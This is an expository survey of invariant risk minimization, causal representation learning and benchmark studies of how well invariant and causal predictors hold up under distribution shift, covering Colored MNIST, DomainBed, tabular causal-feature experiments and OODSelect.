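Colored MNIST has one spurious feature and two environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied cases with more spurious features in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while others, called environmental features, have a relation that changes between environments. If the input is a linear mixture of both kinds, the optimum of the IRM objective is the best invariant predictor only when there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise the optimum relies on environmental features.

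Suppose, for example, that photographs have two environmental features, the greenness and the brightness of the background, each with noise of variance 1. In one country, greenness averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and brightness averages +3 for cows and −3 for camels. In a second country, the averages for greenness and brightness are swapped. Neither feature is invariant, but their sum averages +4 for cows and −4 for camels in both countries, with the same noise. The best weight on the sum is therefore the same in both countries, so IRM's condition allows a classifier to use it. Using the sum lowers the error because it carries information about the label. Adding a third country where both features averaged +1 for cows and −1 for camels would rule the sum out.

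In general, each environment adds one equation that such a combination must satisfy, and a solution exists as long as the equations don't outnumber the environmental features. Photographs presumably have many background features, and few datasets come from that many distinct environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a similar result, in which the required number of environments grows with the number of dimensions. They considered it pessimistic because two or three environments had been enough in their experiments.

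The result for nonlinear networks is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to those seen in training, and all the features everywhere else. On the training data, it is almost identical to the best invariant predictor, and its penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly every input is far from the training data, so the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough there, it is wrong on at least about 97% of inputs. Adding environments helps only if they roughly cover the range of conditions the system will encounter, and in that case ERM should do well too.

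This proves that such a predictor exists and satisfies the objective, but not that training a real network would produce one. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that a network can in effect memorize which inputs belong to the training conditions. The two training environments in Colored MNIST overlap almost completely, since both contain every combination of digit and color.

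### What the gradient penalty misses

Kamath and colleagues found a failure unrelated to the number of environments. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, each +1 or −1. X1 stands for the digit and differs from the label Y in 10% of cases in every environment. X2 stands for the color and differs from Y in 20% of cases in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test. The table gives each method's best solution with unlimited data, with errors measured as half the mean squared error.

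| Method | Prediction when both bits are +1 | Prediction when X1 is +1 and X2 is −1 | Training errors | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, exact version | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The exact version of IRM ignores the color and has the same error in every environment. IRMv1 relies on the color even more than ERM does and has the highest test error of the three.

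This is because the penalty measures only the effect of scaling all the predictions together. In the first training environment, the true average of Y is about 0.946 when both bits are +1, so IRMv1's prediction of 0.956 is slightly too high. When X1 is +1 and X2 is −1, the true average is 0.385, so the prediction of 0.294 is too low. Scaling all the predictions up would reduce the second error and increase the first, and the two effects cancel exactly. They also cancel in the second training environment, where the true averages are 0.929 and 0.5. The penalty is therefore zero in both environments, although the right prediction for a given pair of bits differs between them. The exact version would reject this solution because a more flexible classifier could correct the two cases separately.

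The cancellation holds whatever X2's error rate is, so more data from environments of this type would not reveal it. Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1's solution stays the same with any number of extra training environments in which X2 is wrong less than 28% of the time. Raising λ only makes the predictions depend more on the color. The effect was milder in actual neural networks, possibly because they did not reach the true optimum. IRMv1 lost its advantage on this version of the task but did about as well as ERM.

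Very large penalties also work badly when the data contain ordinary sampling noise. In one calculation, Kamath and colleagues replaced a digit error rate of exactly 25% in three environments with rates of 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and made similarly small changes to the color. The only predictor that still met the strict condition was one that output zero for every input. A moderate λ avoids this, but they knew of no principled way to choose one.

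*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) identifies a further weakness, which matters most for large networks. The derivative in IRMv1 measures how much rescaling could reduce the error. If the error is already close to zero, rescaling can reduce it very little, whichever features the network uses. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that the squared derivative is at most a constant times the total training error. An overparameterized network, which has enough adjustable weights to fit almost any training set, can therefore make the penalty vanish while relying on spurious features. The danger is greatest when the training environments are alike, because a shortcut that works in one then works in all.

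They measured the effect of similarity between environments in a linear simulation with two training environments. They kept the noise level at 0.2 in one environment and lowered it in the other from 2 to 1 to 0.6. The average squared error in IRMv1's weights for the true causes rose from 0.49 to 0.80 to 1.42. Setting those weights to zero would have given an error of 1.

### Repairs, and who chooses the environments

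Yoshida and Slavakis propose to fix this by extrapolating. If the penalty is higher in one environment than in another, their method extends the difference beyond both and penalizes the network as if it had also trained in a more extreme environment. In the simulation, this reduced the error in the causal weights from 0.80 to 0.22 for the middle pair of environments, but only from 1.42 to 1.01 for the most similar pair, where there was little difference to amplify. A variant that penalizes differences between the environments' penalties raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 64.7% to 68.1% with a standard image network.

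*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes another repair, for tasks in which the invariant features completely determine the label. In these tasks, a network can add the background to its features without breaking IRM's condition, because the background adds no further information about the label. Ahuja and colleagues fixed this with an information bottleneck, a constraint that limits how much information the features carry. *DivIL* (2025) describes the opposite mistake, which it calls over-invariance. With few environments and a crude penalty, training can discard useful features that are stable. A developer who strengthens the penalty to remove shortcuts may also remove some causal features.

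IRM can work very well under suitable conditions. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tested it on book reviews, news articles and film plots, each with shortcuts that came from the label itself, from a hidden common cause or from selective sampling. The shortcuts varied in strength between two training environments and reversed in the test. IRM beat ERM in all nine cases, by between 6.9 and 58.1 points, but lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points on data like the training data. The researchers kept a pretrained language model fixed and trained one linear layer on top of it, using tens of thousands of examples. This avoids the overparameterization that Yoshida and Slavakis describe, and the researchers also made sure that the environments differed in the relevant respect.

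IRM has a weaker record with naturally occurring environments. The same paper recounts that Dranker and colleagues found little benefit from IRM when they treated genres of text as environments in a language-inference task. IRM did better when they constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains more generally that a spurious feature can also look invariant if the environments do not vary the right factor. To build environments that vary this factor, someone must already suspect the shortcut.

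These failures are evidence against particular search procedures more than against the stability premise in the argument about endorsed methods. In the two-bit example, the rule that uses only the digit has an error of 0.18 in every environment, as the theory predicts, but IRMv1 doesn't find it. A poor result from IRM is therefore weak evidence that stable relations are useless. A low invariance penalty is also weak evidence that a network has found the causes, so a developer who wants to rely on causal invariance needs some other reason to think that the system uses the right features.

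Human approval of a method can be another way to search for stable relations. In Colored MNIST, the researchers knew that color was irrelevant and removed it by hand. Ordinary training then reached 73.0% on the test, compared with 66.9% for IRM, and did not need separate environments. In the linear model that Rosenfeld and colleagues studied, one fewer environment is needed for each environmental feature that a person correctly removes in advance. Color was easy to identify, though, because the researchers had added it themselves. With an unfamiliar dataset, a person might leave a shortcut in or remove a real cause.

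## Learning causal variables from raw data

IRM learns features from pixels, but its objective doesn't require those features to match separate things in the world. The more ambitious goal of causal representation learning is to take raw data, such as photographs or sensor readings, and recover both the variables that produced it and their causal graph. This graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects.

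Raw data do not come divided into causal variables. If a robot's finger moves and a cube falls, two positions change, but so do many pixels. Pixels and words do not cause what they depict, so replacing "rain" with "sun" in a weather report does not change the weather. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* treats raw data X as the output of an unknown function, X = G(S1, …, Sn). The S's are latent variables, which nobody measures directly, and G is the mixing function that combines them to produce the data.

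### Few mechanisms change at once

The research program in that paper rests on two ideas. The first, the principle of independent causal mechanisms, takes Pearl's idea that disturbing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged and adds that knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. The second, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, says that a small change in the data usually comes from a change in only a few mechanisms. This is an empirical claim, and there may be exceptions to it. A pandemic, for example, could presumably change many mechanisms together.

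If the hypothesis is true, a causal model should need little new data after a shift. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates cause and effect with rain and open umbrellas. Suppose it rains 30% of the time, and a passerby's umbrella is open 90% of the time in rain and 10% in dry weather. A causal model stores these three numbers. A reversed model stores how often umbrellas are open, and how likely rain is when they are open or closed. Both fit the original data perfectly. The table shows how their numbers change if the climate gets wetter, or if a city restricts umbrellas so that 5% are open whatever the weather.

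| Stored probability | At first | Wetter climate | Umbrella restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model: rain | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Causal model: open, if raining | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Causal model: open, if dry | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Reversed model: open | 34% | 58% | 5% |
| Reversed model: rain, if open | 79% | 93% | 30% |
| Reversed model: rain, if closed | 5% | 14% | 30% |

In the wetter climate, the causal model must relearn one number and the reversed model three. If each variable had ten possible values instead of two, the causal model would have to relearn 9 numbers and the reversed model 99. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of the ten-valued case. The causal model adapted faster. Its lead was largest in the first 10 to 20 new examples, and the two models eventually did equally well.

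However, *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2020) showed that the speed of adaptation depends mostly on how far the parameters have to move, so counting parameters does not prove which model adapts faster. On a log-odds scale, the total squared distance for the wetter climate is 1.6 for the causal model and 4.1 for the reversed one. For the umbrella restrictions, it is 27.0 for the causal model and 14.9 for the reversed one. Almost all of the 27.0 comes from the drop from 90% to 5%.

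In simulations with 20-valued variables, Le Priol and colleagues also found cases where the reversed model adapted faster after a change to the effect. The causal model had a larger advantage after changes to the cause, so it still adapted faster on average when the two kinds of change were equally common. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) also reports a modest benefit. Causal models adapted slightly faster than other structured models, and most updates were to the parts that the shift had affected.

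Adapting with only a little data is also a different benefit from staying accurate when conditions change, because it still requires data from the new conditions. It would help a hospital that can label a few hundred of its own X-rays, but not a space telescope with one chance to deploy.

### What the data can determine

A latent variable is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one candidate for it, apart from harmless differences such as its name or unit. Data from a single environment usually leave many. Suppose that a lamp's brightness S1 and a camera's angle S2 determine an image, and that both are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two blends:

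T1 = (S1 + S2)/√2 and T2 = (S1 − S2)/√2

T1 and T2 are also independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and anyone who knows them can calculate S1 and S2. The blends explain every image as well as brightness and angle do, so collecting more images does not help tell the two pairs apart.

A second environment can help distinguish the two descriptions. If someone raises the variance of the lamp's brightness to 9, only one variance changes in the description that uses S1 and S2. In the description that uses the blends, both variances rise to 5 and the blends become correlated, with a coefficient of 0.8. A researcher who expects sparse shifts will therefore prefer to describe the data by brightness and angle.

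Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove a general result of this kind for linear mixing functions. Data collected without interventions, together with data from enough environments with interventions on the latent variables, determine the variables up to name and scale, the causal graph, and which variables each intervention affected. The number of environments needed grows in proportion to the number of variables if each intervention affects only one, but with the logarithm of that number if interventions can affect several at once. The main requirement is that, for any two variables, some environment has an intervention on the first but not the second, and another has the reverse. If the combinations are chosen well, 13 environments with interventions are enough to meet this requirement for 1,000 variables.

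Photographs are not linear mixtures, and the conditions for nonlinear ones are much stricter. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, list what the closest existing proofs assume all at once:

- Each intervention changes the mechanism of exactly one variable.
- It cuts that variable off from its usual causes.
- Every variable undergoes two such interventions, which differ sufficiently.
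- The samples are independent of each other, unlike successive frames of a video.
- The number of latent variables is known.

Acartürk and colleagues relax the conditions on interventions and accept a weaker result. They prove that their method recovers the disturbed variables as a block, without necessarily separating them. For a robot arm, this could mean a set of numbers from which one could calculate all the joint angles, although no single number is a joint angle. In a simulated robot task that also violated the last two assumptions, the method kept significant information about the block.

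### From images to a graph, and a physical test

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods on a device whose causal variables they controlled. The device is a closed tunnel with a colored light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarizing filters between them. The five variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters.

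One of the methods, which Buchholz and colleagues published in 2023, uses contrasts between environments. It goes from images to a graph as follows:

1. The researchers choose a linear causal model for the five inputs and collect 10,000 images with it. They then collect 10,000 more for each input, with that input's average shifted, which makes 60,000 images from six environments.
2. A neural network turns each image into five numbers, its candidates for the latent variables.
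3. Training adjusts the network so that these numbers help to distinguish undisturbed images from those in each disturbed environment.
4. The graph comes from which numbers the comparisons need. If recognizing a disturbance of the third variable takes the first number as well as the third, the method draws an arrow from the first variable to the third.

The last step works because the probability of any set of values is a product with one factor for each mechanism. When the method compares a disturbed environment with the undisturbed one, the factors for the unchanged mechanisms cancel. This leaves the factor for the disturbed variable, which depends only on that variable and its direct causes.

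The method did fairly well on images from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel, with an average correlation of 0.89 between recovered and true variables and 2 errors in the graph. On the real images, the correlation fell to 0.29 and the graph had 7.6 errors on average, which is high because five variables form only ten pairs. Five runs from different random starting points produced very different graphs. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise from the flickering light source and the camera, since the method's theory and code assume that the same inputs always produce the same image.

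The second method compares different kinds of measurement of the same scene. It recovered the light's color settings from the camera and the light sensors, but not the filter angles, even when it could compare the images with a sensor that measured an angle almost directly. The third method uses sequences over time and information about which variable someone changed at each step. It failed on both the real and the simulated data.

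The images contained the necessary information, since an ordinary network trained on images labeled with the true settings could reliably recover all five. The test also favored the methods in other ways, because the researchers generated the inputs to match each method's assumptions and the physics is simple. But it covered only one method from each family, and Gamella and colleagues could not rule out that the second and third would have succeeded with a different network architecture.

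### Choosing which relation to hold fixed

A less demanding approach leaves the variables unnamed and only requires a representation to keep some relation stable. Which relation that should be depends on the direction of causation. Suppose that at every hospital, a symptom occurs in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. At a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, 47% of those with the symptom are ill. At a hospital where half of patients have the disease, the figure is 89%. IRM would reject the symptom because the best prediction from it varies between hospitals, even though the process that produces the symptom never changes.

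Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to infer the right requirement from the data. Their method, SaCRL, considers three candidate causal structures, each with its own invariance:

- The label causes the features, so the distribution of the features at a given label should be stable.
- The features cause the label and a hidden confounder affects the features, so the distribution of the label at given features should be stable. This is the requirement that IRM imposes.
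- A hidden confounder affects both the label and some of its effects, so the distribution of the learned features should be stable overall.

During training, SaCRL measures how badly its representation violates each requirement and gives the most weight to the one it violates least. It therefore selects one of three templates rather than reconstructing a graph of individual variables.

On a version of Colored MNIST with 5,000 images per environment, it selected the first structure, which Behnam and Wang regard as the true one, in 92% of runs. When the relationship between color and label reversed, its accuracy was 45.2%, compared with 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM. Behnam and Wang attribute IRM's low accuracy to imposing the wrong invariance.

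That explanation is doubtful. Accuracy varied across random seeds by more than 10 points for both IRM and ERM, so a gap of 6 points over five seeds could easily be chance. Another method, CIRCE, imposes the supposedly correct invariance but scored only 10.3%. In Colored MNIST, the digit's shape also has a stable relation to the label in both directions, so a rule based on shape satisfies IRM's requirement too.

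The 45.2% is also below the 50% that guessing gives. Behnam and Wang chose the strength of their penalty based on accuracy in the test environment.

The evidence that SaCRL can identify a structure is better. On five tasks built from published causal networks, it chose the correct structure in 75% to 95% of runs, although Behnam and Wang kept only tasks in which the competing invariance was clearly violated. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, none of the three invariances held exactly, whichever style Behnam and Wang left out of training.

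### Causal variables that people may not recognize

Lee and colleagues describe the field's aim as representations with interpretability "baked in". Identifiability falls short of this aim because a method can return a number that rises and falls with the lamp's brightness, but someone still has to work out what the number represents.

Learning causal variables from raw data is sometimes easy. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) fits on/off latent variables to images of balls in trays, draws new samples from the fitted distribution and searches for the graph that best explains those samples. When the researchers plotted each variable's effect on the image, the variables for the balls appeared as dark patches at particular places in the trays. But the process that generated the images contained such variables, whereas nobody has designed genetic or financial data around concepts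 that people already have.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* points out that the variables a method finds also depend on the disturbances in its data. Suppose that the lamp and camera share a mount, so that every disturbance changes T1 but not T2. The blends then give the sparser description, and a method that looks for sparse shifts will return them. A predictor built on T1 might be stable as long as the mount stays in place, but few people would call "brightness plus angle" a cause.

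Familiar concepts can also be poor causal variables. Total cholesterol is a standard medical measurement, but two treatments that lower it by the same amount can have different effects on the heart, depending on which kind of cholesterol they reduce. "Lower total cholesterol" is therefore not a well-defined intervention. A doctor could understand and approve of a rule based on the total, and the rule could still fail when a new treatment changes the proportions of the different kinds.

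The endorsement premise therefore requires people to have the right variables as well as sensible views about how those variables are related. At present, people are better at finding the variables, at least in simple systems. In the light tunnel, a network trained on human-supplied labels succeeded, while methods that had to discover the variables mostly failed. If discovery methods improve, some systems may rely on stable causes that nobody has a concept for. A developer who rewarded only methods that people understand would then reject some of the methods most likely to keep working after a shift. The remaining reason to prefer endorsed methods would be that people can foresee how those methods will fail.

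## Tests of causal and invariant predictors on real data

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty algorithms for domain generalization, the problem of training in several environments and predicting well in a new one. They had tested these algorithms on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings, so it was hard to tell which ones worked. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight other algorithms, including IRM, under equal conditions. Its testbed, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets. In one dataset the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and in another they are places where automatic cameras photograph wildlife. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment at a time, trained on the rest and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They trained 45,900 networks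 in total.

ERM averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and the best of the nine algorithms 67.2%. On four of the collections, ERM also beat the best results in the earlier literature, by between 0.8 and 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this came from a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which is training on altered copies of the pictures, such as crops, mirror images and recolored versions. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features, so its use makes ERM a less pure case of selection for success. Turning a tenth of the training pictures gray, for example, reflects a person's judgment that color should not matter much.

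On Colored MNIST, IRM beat ERM by a large margin under only one of the three ways of choosing settings. The table gives average accuracy over three test environments, in which color matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time.

| Basis for choosing the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
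| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM's lead of almost 12 points depends on access to the test environment, which it also had in the original experiment. Even with that access, IRM averaged 69.0% on the other six datasets, compared with 70.7% for ERM.

More varied training environments may help more than a better algorithm. In experiments in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), adding a Colored MNIST training environment in which color usually indicated the opposite class brought the algorithms' accuracy in the hardest environment much closer to their typical accuracy, while adding another environment in which color indicated the usual class did not. Success on artificial tasks is also a poor predictor of success on natural ones. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*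 (2026) recounts that even methods that did very well on artificial shifts still lost a lot of accuracy on WILDS, a later collection of ten real-world datasets.

### Causes that people picked

An algorithm can fail to find the causes, so DomainBed leaves open how well a predictor would do if someone supplied them. Nastl and Hardt tested this on tables of data whose columns, such as age and education, people can judge one by one. They took 16 prediction tasks from 11 sources, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they consulted existing research and sorted the features into overlapping groups:

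- **Causal** features almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them.
- **Arguably causal** features include all of these, plus any that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them.
- **Anti-causal** features are almost certainly effects of the target.

One task is to predict whether a survey respondent has a diagnosis of diabetes, with racial groups as the environments.

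| Group | Features in the diabetes task |
|---|---|
| Causal | sex, education, former smoking, marital status |
| Added in the arguably causal group | obesity, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health, use of health care |
| Anti-causal | high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, heart attack, stroke, health insurance |

Obesity is only arguably causal because, although it raises the risk of diabetes, insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. Health insurance counts as an effect because the cost of treatment gives people with diabetes a reason to get insured.

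Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model on each group of features and tested them in environments held out of training. In all 16 tasks, models using every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the training environments and the new ones. Models using the arguably causal features came second, and those using the strictly causal features came last. For diabetes, the plotted accuracies within each population were all within about a point of each other, near 87.5% in the training population and 83% in the new one.

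The causal features did not reduce the loss of accuracy either. Models with every feature lost significantly less accuracy than causal models in seven tasks. Causal models lost less in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, because they predicted the more common outcome for practically everyone. If "endorsed" means "restricted to known causes", then the claims that endorsed methods are more accurate after a shift and that they lose less accuracy both fail on these data. Nastl and Hardt did not test the third claim, that people can foresee the models' failures.

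Five of the tasks had anti-causal features. Models using only these features did no better than always predicting the more common outcome, and in two tasks they did extremely badly after the shift. Yet adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. One possible reason is that accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls. Suppose 13% of people have diabetes and high blood pressure raises the chance to 25%. Blood pressure alone would never change the prediction, but it might when combined with obesity and a poor diet.

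Algorithms were no better than people at choosing causes. Invariant causal prediction, which tests every subset of features, selected a cause in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm selected the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment. IRM and similar methods could be run on the eight tasks with enough training environments, where they never improved on ordinary models that used the arguably causal features.

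Nastl and Hardt tried 500 random sets of features for each task to check whether mislabeling a few features could explain the result. Only a few sets did significantly better than the full set, all in the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Those sets all left out the skill that the question tests, which is one of the clearest causes in the study. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this.

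### A strict list and a generous one

The strict causal sets were often too small to be useful. For hospital deaths, Nastl and Hardt kept 5 features out of 7,491, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome. When such a model performs worse than one with over a thousand times as many features, it is most likely because the missing features carried information, so the result is only weak evidence that causal relations are unstable.

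The arguably causal features are a fairer test of human judgment. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on eight of the datasets. The table shows average accuracy for boosted decision trees, a standard method for tabular data, and for a simple neural network.

| Features | Trees, familiar data | Trees, new environments | Network, familiar data | Network, new environments |
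|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 69.7% |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 81.9% | 73.8% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |

After the shift, the trees score about 7 points lower with the strict list than with all the features. With the generous list, the trees score 0.3 points lower and the network scores 0.5 points higher. These are averages over five random settings, without tuning, so half a point means little. Restricting a model to features that plausibly matter would therefore have sacrificed almost no accuracy here, but it would not have made the model meaningfully more robust.

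People chose the causal sets, so the study is evidence about the endorsement premise as well as about stability. Nastl and Hardt consulted published research and a medical practitioner, which is more care than most developers would take, and the sets they were most confident in did worst. But people do not usually insist on using only causes. A doctor would use high blood pressure as a sign of possible diabetes, and would think it strange for a method to ignore it. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the rule "use only the causes", which a person might adopt after reading about causal invariance, than against methods that practitioners already approve of.

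### Causes that did not stay stable

Machlanski and colleagues re-examined the three datasets where causal models had fallen furthest behind (income, voting and public health coverage). Nastl and Hardt had plotted how much each feature's relation to the target changed between environments. Many of the features whose relations changed most were ones they had labeled causal or arguably causal, including place of birth and race for income, and age and certain disabilities for health coverage. A model restricted to the causal features therefore kept some of the least stable relations, while many of the non-causal features it excluded had relations that hardly changed.

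Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either mislabeled some features or missed hidden confounders. In their view, the study therefore shows the theorem's conditions failing and does not test what happens when they hold. Nastl and Hardt would mostly agree, since they say their findings do not contradict the theory. Some of the instability may also be harmless. The relation between a target and one cause taken alone depends on how common the other causes are, so it can change between two regions even if the full mechanism is the same in both.

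This reply preserves the stability premise but weakens the endorsement premise. If relations that careful researchers judged to be causal were among the least stable in the data, then human judgment about causes was a poor guide to stability, whether or not true causal relations would have been stable.

Another explanation, from Nastl and Hardt, is that causal effects often vary from place to place. Smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, for example, but did much less in California. Class size is correctly labeled a cause in this example, but the size of its effect changes. A complete account of teaching would presumably include whatever differs between the two states, and the relation between class size and outcomes might be stable once those differences are included. But a person who approves a rule about class size is approving one that leaves them out.

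### Shifts that benchmarks leave out

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a classifier for collapsed lungs that had learned to detect chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it. This shortcut would work at any hospital where most of the X-rays show patients already under treatment, so testing the classifier at a second hospital of that kind would not reveal the problem. The classifier would fail on undiagnosed patients, the ones who need it.

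Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks do not reliably expose models that rely on spurious features. When researchers train many models and plot each one's in-distribution accuracy (on data like the training data) against its out-of-distribution accuracy (on shifted data), the points often lie close to a rising line. This pattern is called accuracy on the line. Many researchers take it to mean that harmful shortcuts are rare, since a model that gained accuracy by using one should do worse after the shift. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift would expose reliance on spurious features, and prove that the line disappears when these hold. Salaudeen describes one such condition in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation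 Learning*: the non-causal correlations must reverse, or become much noisier, in the new environment. Most of the leading datasets in the 2025 audit still showed the line.

The audit explains why ERM does so well on these benchmarks, but whether they are misleading depends on what a developer wants to know. If shifts between real hospitals or states seldom reverse a shortcut, a benchmark with few reversals measures average performance fairly but is a poor guide to the rare case in which a shortcut fails completely. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest building tests around events that disturb many correlations at once, such as a pandemic.

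A benchmark can also contain harmful shifts that its average conceals. Suppose that 80% of the test photographs show animals by day and 20% by night. A weak model is right on 70% of the day pictures and 50% of the night ones, and a strong model on 90% and 30%. Overall the strong model wins, by 78% to 66%, although it is much worse at night. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to find such groups without knowing in advance what the pictures have in common:

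1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same training data.
2. Record each model's in-distribution accuracy and which of the shifted examples it gets right.
3. Search for a subset of the shifted examples, of a chosen size, on which the models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worst relative to the others.
4. Check the pattern on models that played no part in the search.

The table shows the largest subsets in which the correlation between the two accuracies was −0.3 or lower.

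| Dataset | Shifted examples | Largest subset with the reversed pattern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumor slides, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects from several photo collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumor slides, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
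| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The pattern also appeared in models kept out of the search, which suggests that it was not a chance result of searching so many examples. It was somewhat weaker when those models had a different architecture from the ones used in the search. Random subsets still showed the rising line. The examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the subsets found by the search are not simply collections of hard cases. Some of these subsets also make sense to a person. In one, better chest X-ray models did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The wildlife subset contained partly hidden animals and infrared pictures, while the excluded pictures tended to show animals in daylight at the center of the frame.

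The X-ray result is less alarming than the 77% figure makes it seem. The correlation was −0.60 in the selected 77% of the shifted X-rays, but 0.86 across all of them. For both to be true, accuracy on the remaining 23% must have risen more than three times as steeply, from worse models to better ones, as it fell on the selected 77%. The better models were therefore worse on most patients, perhaps only slightly, and much better on the rest.

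Differences in labeling, as well as shortcuts, could cause a reversal. If the training hospitals label borderline X-rays differently from the test hospital, a model that has learned the training hospitals' habits more exactly will disagree with the test hospital's labels more often. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues compared stronger with weaker models, all trained to predict well. They did not train a causal model and show that it does better on these subsets. They do establish that a rising line for a whole test set is poor evidence that stronger models do better for every group of patients in it.

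### When a hidden cause shifts

Reddy and colleagues accept that using every feature helps, and they attribute this to hidden confounders. When the task is to predict who receives food stamps, for example, each state's economic policies may affect both household income and who gets the benefit, but the data don't record those policies. When the policies differ between states, so does the relation between the target and its observed causes. States also set their own eligibility rules. Whether these rules count as a hidden cause or as a difference in the mechanism itself, a model without data on them is likely to predict poorly in states where the rules differ.

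The remedy that Reddy and colleagues propose is to let the prediction rule vary with the environment, which is nearly the opposite of looking for one rule that suits them all. Suppose that a hidden variable has the same value m throughout an environment, and that

- X ← m + noise with variance 1
- Y ← X − 2m

Across environments, m has mean 0 and variance 9. Within each environment, Y rises by one unit for each unit of X. But environments with a high average X have a low average Y, so least squares on the pooled data gives Y = −0.8X. This slope has the wrong sign, but the mean squared error is only 3.6. The rule with the true causal coefficient, Y = X, has an error of 36 because it leaves out m. Always guessing zero would give an error of 10.

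Since the average of X in an environment equals m, the rule Y = X − 2 × (average X) predicts Y perfectly. Applying it in a new environment requires a batch of X values from that environment, but no labels. In a similar simulation, Reddy and colleagues found that a model trained on X alone got the sign wrong, and that IRM behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics for each environment corrected the sign. A feature that tracked the hidden variable but did not cause the target improved the predictions further.

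Their evidence that hidden confounders are the cause in real data is weaker. They measured four kinds of change between environments in eight datasets and found all four in every dataset. Hidden confounding would produce that result, but so would a change in the target's mechanism. Some of the numbers also cannot be right. For diabetes, they report a value of 2.13 for how much information the target adds about the environment once the features are known, but a yes-or-no target cannot add more than one bit. An identity links the four measures, and the other three imply a value of about 0.06 for diabetes and between 0.02 and 0.42 across the eight datasets. The relation between features and target therefore probably does change, but by far less than they report.

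A stand-in for a hidden variable helps only as long as it tracks that variable. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* gives the example of a language model that learns to treat the source "Amazon" as a sign that a review is positive. If reviews from that source later become mostly negative, the model will fail. The advice to include everything informative therefore has the same weakness as the least-squares rule in the earlier three-variable example, which relied on an effect of the target whose relationship to the target then changed.

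### Small gains in intensive care

Methods based on invariance have had some success with hospital data. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) tested anchor regression, which penalizes mistakes that vary systematically between environments, on records from several intensive-care units. The task was to predict a patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. The anchor was the dataset each patient came from. A version based on boosted trees lowered the mean squared error by about 1% on four unfamiliar datasets and by about 3% on a fifth, from a children's unit. The linear version improved predictions by 1% to 3% on three datasets, of which only the children's unit had also improved with boosted trees.

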